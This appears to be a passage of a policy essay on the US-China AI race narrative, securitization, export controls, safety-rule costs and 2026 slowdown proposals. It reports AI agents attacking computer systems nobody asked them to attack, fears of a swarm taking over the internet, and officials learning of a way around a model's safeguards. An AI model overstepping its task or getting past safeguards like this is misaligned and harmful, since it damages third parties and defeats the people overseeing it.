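A defender of Aschenbrenner could say that governments were always going to treat AI as a security matter, so he only told them early. Leicht disputed this in March 2025, just after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their plan for deterrence. He used "securitization" to mean the transfer of decisions about AI from companies and civilian officials to the national-security establishment, which is more concrete than persuasion.

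He saw little sign of it at the time. AI contracts made up a tiny part of the American defence budget, and nothing suggested that the Pentagon was hiring leading researchers or buying chips in large numbers. The Chinese government treated its AI companies more like carmakers than arms contractors. Washington also had good reasons to stay out. People were already willing to pay for AI, investors were covering the cost, and competition pushed the companies to keep making progress. Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted less government and less spending.

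Yet many people spoke as if a takeover by the security agencies were certain, and Leicht noticed that several of them stood to gain from it. An established AI company could use close ties to the government to shut out newcomers, and defence contractors wanted the contracts. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might accept rules for a strategic weapon. Other people heard these predictions and recast their own proposals in security terms to avoid being left behind, which made the predictions seem even more credible.

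Leicht feared that secrecy would let officials dismiss outside experts for not having seen the real capabilities, and would remove decisions from public scrutiny. He also expected a military contest to make companies cut more corners. His most serious objection was that securitization is irreversible, because classified information stays classified, favoured companies keep their position and the Pentagon defends its budget.

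Securitization can be reversed. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition until the 1990s, then let ordinary software companies export it. The internet, which Leicht offers as an example of a technology that largely escaped securitization, grew out of a Pentagon project. But these changes took many years. If AI advances nearly as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a policy that takes a decade to undo may in practice be permanent.

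Leicht describes how a prediction could fulfil itself, but he does not measure how much this one did. He grants that an external shock could bring in the security agencies anyway. A sufficiently alarming AI model would be such a shock.

### What a race would risk

Rendall and his colleagues list three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States could lose, the race could provoke a war, or the winner could lose control of the superintelligence. The first danger will not persuade a hawk to oppose the race, since the fear of losing is also a reason to go faster. War and loss of control threaten the winner as well.

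Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make war more likely, partly because nobody can count AI the way inspectors count missiles. Two governments could look at the same evidence, each conclude that it was stronger, and both enter a crisis expecting to win. A race would also push armies to automate faster, leaving leaders less time to think. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Some specialists are less worried. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make a government quick to shoot.

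On loss of control, they argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so a race favours whoever takes less care. A race also leaves less time for safety research, draws money away from it, and encourages secrecy, which keeps outsiders from checking the work. Aschenbrenner accepts that this danger exists and proposes a long lead as the solution. Rendall and his colleagues answer that his plan assumes a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that a dictator in the United States could exploit an American monopoly on superintelligence just as Beijing could exploit a Chinese one.

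Their own proposal requires less trust than a treaty. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet warhead would have endangered everyone. A country that learned how to keep advanced AI under control would have the same reason to tell its rivals. The parallel is not exact, because a technique that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, while a lock on a warhead does not make it more destructive.

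### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Many of the people who defended American strategy to him this way began by saying they were not experts on China. The critics' objection also depends on facts about China, because American rhetoric could hardly speed China up if it were already developing AI as fast as it could.

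Beijing's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims to raise productivity by spreading AI through the economy, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, repeats much of its wording almost verbatim, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan does mention AGI, which is new for a document of its rank, but says only that China will explore paths towards it. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reads "explore" as a hedge, a sign that Beijing isn't convinced that building ever-larger models is the only way. The Chinese phrase translated as AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the clause takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

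But the same plan also pledges "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for global leadership in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Trivium China connects that phrase with technological self-reliance. A country racing for superintelligence would want its own supply of advanced chips, but so would a country that had faced several years of American export controls.

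China's spending also suggests something short of an all-out race. *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026) describes a state venture fund of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, for AI, robotics and other emerging technologies. Stargate alone promised $500 billion of computing for one American company. The figures are not directly comparable, since the fund excludes Chinese companies' own spending. A smaller budget also doesn't prove a smaller ambition, because export controls limit how many of the best chips Chinese companies can buy, however much they spend. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes these companies' focus on other kinds of progress both to such constraints and to Beijing's priorities.

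Chinese companies talk about AGI much more openly than their government does. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said for years that AGI is the goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a step on the way to superintelligence. Chinese developers had also built seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models on the Artificial Analysis index in March 2026, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that by June they were trying to catch up on AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not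 yet in superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an exception.

The race narrative is therefore about half right. Several Chinese companies are racing to build AGI. But as far as its public documents show, the government cares more about getting AI into factories and offices and keeping control of it than about reaching superintelligence first. Rendall and his colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence but might feel forced to if the narrative took hold. They could be wrong, since a secret state programme would not appear in a Five-Year Plan, but anyone who claims that one exists needs evidence.

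American rhetoric probably explains little of what Chinese companies are doing. They can see what American models do and how much money those models make, and they would want to match them whatever language Washington used. The framing is more likely to affect Beijing through the policies it helps to justify, such as a ban on chips that Chinese companies need. Officials there can't ignore such a ban, though they may discount an essay by a former OpenAI employee.

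Beijing's language about AI has begun to change. On November 16, 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article is compatible with Aschenbrenner's expectation that a government that took superintelligence seriously would want to get it first. But it presented AI as the threat and humanity as what needs protecting, and Deogin thought this view of the problem could give rivals something to agree on. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

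## How Washington has used the China argument, 2017 to 2026

The race narrative is older than the campaign to use it for safety. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

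In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg used the China argument to resist regulation of his company. He was testifying to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and he warned that the country would fall behind Chinese competitors if lawmakers restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition. AI companies later made much the same argument against safety rules, but Zuckerberg made it six years before "Situational Awareness" and without relying on a theory of superintelligence.

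Military contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI also cited China and asked for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, under Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold increase in military spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

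### The chip controls of 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work on this policy to a few people who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, led CSET and worked at Schmidt's commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became White House advisers on technology. CSET had received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for a good deal of AI safety research. Transformer's article does not flatter the foundation, which is now called Coefficient Giving and is Transformer's main funder.

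CSET's researchers had been making the case in public for years. Carrick Flynn published recommendations on export controls for AI in February 2020, and Saif Khan told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips. The government gave more conventional reasons, saying that China was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to watch its own citizens. An official who had never thought about runaway AI could support the controls for those reasons. People close to the safety field clearly shaped the policy, but nobody can show that it would have failed without them.

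After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, senior officials took up ideas that had long circulated among people worried about superintelligence: that AGI was near, that it might arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The report of Schmidt's commission had described China as a rival in a broad contest over technology. By the end of Biden's term, many in Washington thought the first country to build AGI would win that contest.

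### One argument for opposite policies

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, saying it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. The China argument may also have contributed to the veto.

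That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. The commission proposed no specific investments, and Congress was free to ignore the recommendation. AE Studio had spent the previous months interesting congressional staff in an AI safety project on the same scale. There is no sign that one proposal led to the other, but the Manhattan Project comparison can evidently be used as easily to argue for building AGI as for making it safe.

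Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then his chief adviser on AI, said the model showed Trump was right to revoke the order, which had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It called for fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and less regulation by the states. It also told agencies to test advanced models for national-security risks and to invest in research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Safety advocates had wanted both measures and got them from an administration that disliked the phrase "AI safety", though neither measure forced companies to slow down.

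The China argument does not always persuade Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that America would lose the AI race with China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Both sides of the dispute over selling chips to China say they are trying to beat China. Chhabra (2025), by then at Anthropic, told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, calls the export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. Six days after Chhabra's testimony, Trump announced he would let Nvidia sell its powerful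 H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut.

Anthropic and Sacks mean different things by winning. Anthropic means reaching very powerful AI first, which makes every chip that goes to China a loss, while Sacks means having most of the world run on American technology, which makes a sale a gain. His position is coherent, but it is a weak argument against safety tests on the most advanced models, because a country competing for customers can still win if it reaches AGI a few weeks later.

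### Whether safety rules would cost America its lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for deregulators' proposal that governments give up safety oversight to stay ahead. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether giving up oversight would make a country safer. It would do so only if the lead lasted, rules slowed companies down, and the gain in speed outweighed the added danger.

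On the first point, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A benchmark gap is a rough measure of a lead, but if leads do vanish that fast, that also undermines Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on a long lead. Abiri is less convincing when he says that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. Much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation, and building a cleaner car is a different problem from deciding when an AI model is safe to release. His last point, which doesn't depend on that claim, is that without rules, companies may release models that help terrorists make biological weapons, or build systems that nobody can control. An American lead would not protect Americans from either danger.

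Scott Alexander, a blogger who wants America to reach superintelligence before China, estimated the cost of safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The main American bills of 2025 called for the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guessed that the testing might cost $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a leading model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost to about 1% of training costs, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of demands. Since America had about ten times China's computing power, the combined 2% would mean it could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times.

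Alexander also estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth one to two years. If time scales with the logarithm of computing power, a 2% cost equals roughly three to six days. Chip sales matter far more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed the sales then under discussion. Yet Sacks opposed safety rules and favoured selling chips.

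Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that safety work can't be separated from the rest of a company, and that the extra coordination slows everyone down. Alexander replied that his 1% estimate already included this. Neither has measured the slowdown. Even if his estimate was ten times too low, the bills he discussed would cause a delay of only a month or two. But the estimate doesn't cover stronger measures, such as a cap on computing power for training or a mandatory wait between models.

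Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and safety organisations use a supposed race with China to set the acceptable level of risk themselves, and to put AI into military systems that would fail older safety tests. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the formal analysis of risk. Starr thought engineers should estimate a danger and let society decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. The United States developed such standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West call the recent change "safety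 revisionism", because terms like "safety case" and "red-teaming" still sound reassuring but have lost their strict engineering meaning.

The nuclear example supports them on one point, since it shows that a country can race and still set demanding standards. They make a good case that people use China to excuse weaker testing, but examples of military systems that failed after officials approved them below the old threshold would make it stronger.

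### How far safety advocates are responsible

The Manhattan Project recommendation dismayed many effective altruists, who argued online about whether their movement had helped produce it. Some thought it had, because Aschenbrenner came from their circles and got many of his ideas there. Others answered that nobody had made him write his chapter on China. A harsher critic said that a movement can't spend years telling people that superintelligence is near and immensely powerful and then be shocked when some of them ignore the warning and try to build it first. One advocate replied that what the movement said about superintelligence seemed to be true, and asked whether the critic would have preferred that it lie.

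Their evidence was poor. One person went through the witnesses who had testified to the commission and found that only CSET had ties to the movement. On a quick reading, neither of CSET's two testimonies seemed to call for an arms race. Another person had heard a rumour that leading figures in AI policy agreed with Aschenbrenner about China, and thought it about as likely to be false as true.

Safety advocates did not contribute to Zuckerberg's testimony, the contractors' lobbying or the campaign against SB 1047, a bill many of them supported. Companies that wanted lighter regulation were using the China argument by 2018, and would surely have used it against any serious AI law.

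Chip controls are different because people close to the safety field argued for them early and later held some of the posts responsible for implementing them. These advocates disagree about whether the controls helped start a race. Some regard the controls as a declaration of hostility that made cooperation harder, while defenders note that they held China back without directly speeding up American AI, and both views may be right.

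The advocates probably also helped make AGI the goal of the race with China. Schmidt's commission wanted America to lead in AI generally. Three years later, the congressional commission wanted a national programme to reach AGI. By then, people who feared AGI had done a great deal to persuade Washington that it was possible and would be decisive. Altman's 2017 pitch shows that a company could have brought the idea to Washington without them, but it probably would have taken longer.

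### The order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

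The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and Anthropic said other companies' models could do the same. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and it was already on bad terms with the government. Earlier that year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

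In late June officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), though safety researchers do not use that word to mean loyalty to a country.

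Many safety advocates want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, and so does Anthropic, provided that the law sets out a fair process based on technical facts. The order showed how quickly officials could act once they treated a model as a security threat. But it relied on a law about foreigners, so on paper it barred a Canadian working on Fable's safeguards from using the model but not an American criminal. Loss of control, which is a danger whatever the user's nationality, was not a factor.

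### The calls to slow down

Dario Amodei had long said that democracies must build powerful AI before China does. Earlier in 2026 he had called it untenable to slow the technology substantially, because authoritarian countries would keep going. In September he changed his mind, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

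Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading AI company, limits on the pace of development across the democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Trump rejected the idea within days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also called the proposed slowdown a conspiracy that helped China. Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

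Trump's rejection was less complete than it sounded. The White House later issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Trump had objected to slowing down, which using evaluators doesn't require.

Other critics distrusted the source of the argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself.

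In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wanted Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also proposed a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an established company shapes for its own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

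Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought Amodei's plan too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and then a serious attempt at a deal with China. By Amodei's own figures, even his plan needs China's help unless export controls extend the American lead considerably. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Anthropic had put the lead in May at several months or more.

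### The talks with Beijing

In September Trump also received Xi Jinping on a state visit. The United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

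Securitization has not ruled out all cooperation. The two governments kept talking even though both treat AI as a matter of national security and Bessent had written earlier in the year that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. Each has a selfish reason to want a warning if the other loses control of a system.

Still, rivals often set up hotlines. Washington and Moscow installed theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building nuclear weapons for more than two decades. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the understanding Bessent described would extend an earlier one, if it holds. There is also some evidence that talk of an AI race makes agreement harder. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the AI Action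 Plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about global dominance had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

Deogin predicted that rivals who see AI as a matter of national survival would refuse to hold back. A limit on how fast each country may develop AI would test that prediction, but neither government had announced one by early December. A hotline doesn't test it, because setting one up requires neither country to give up any capability.
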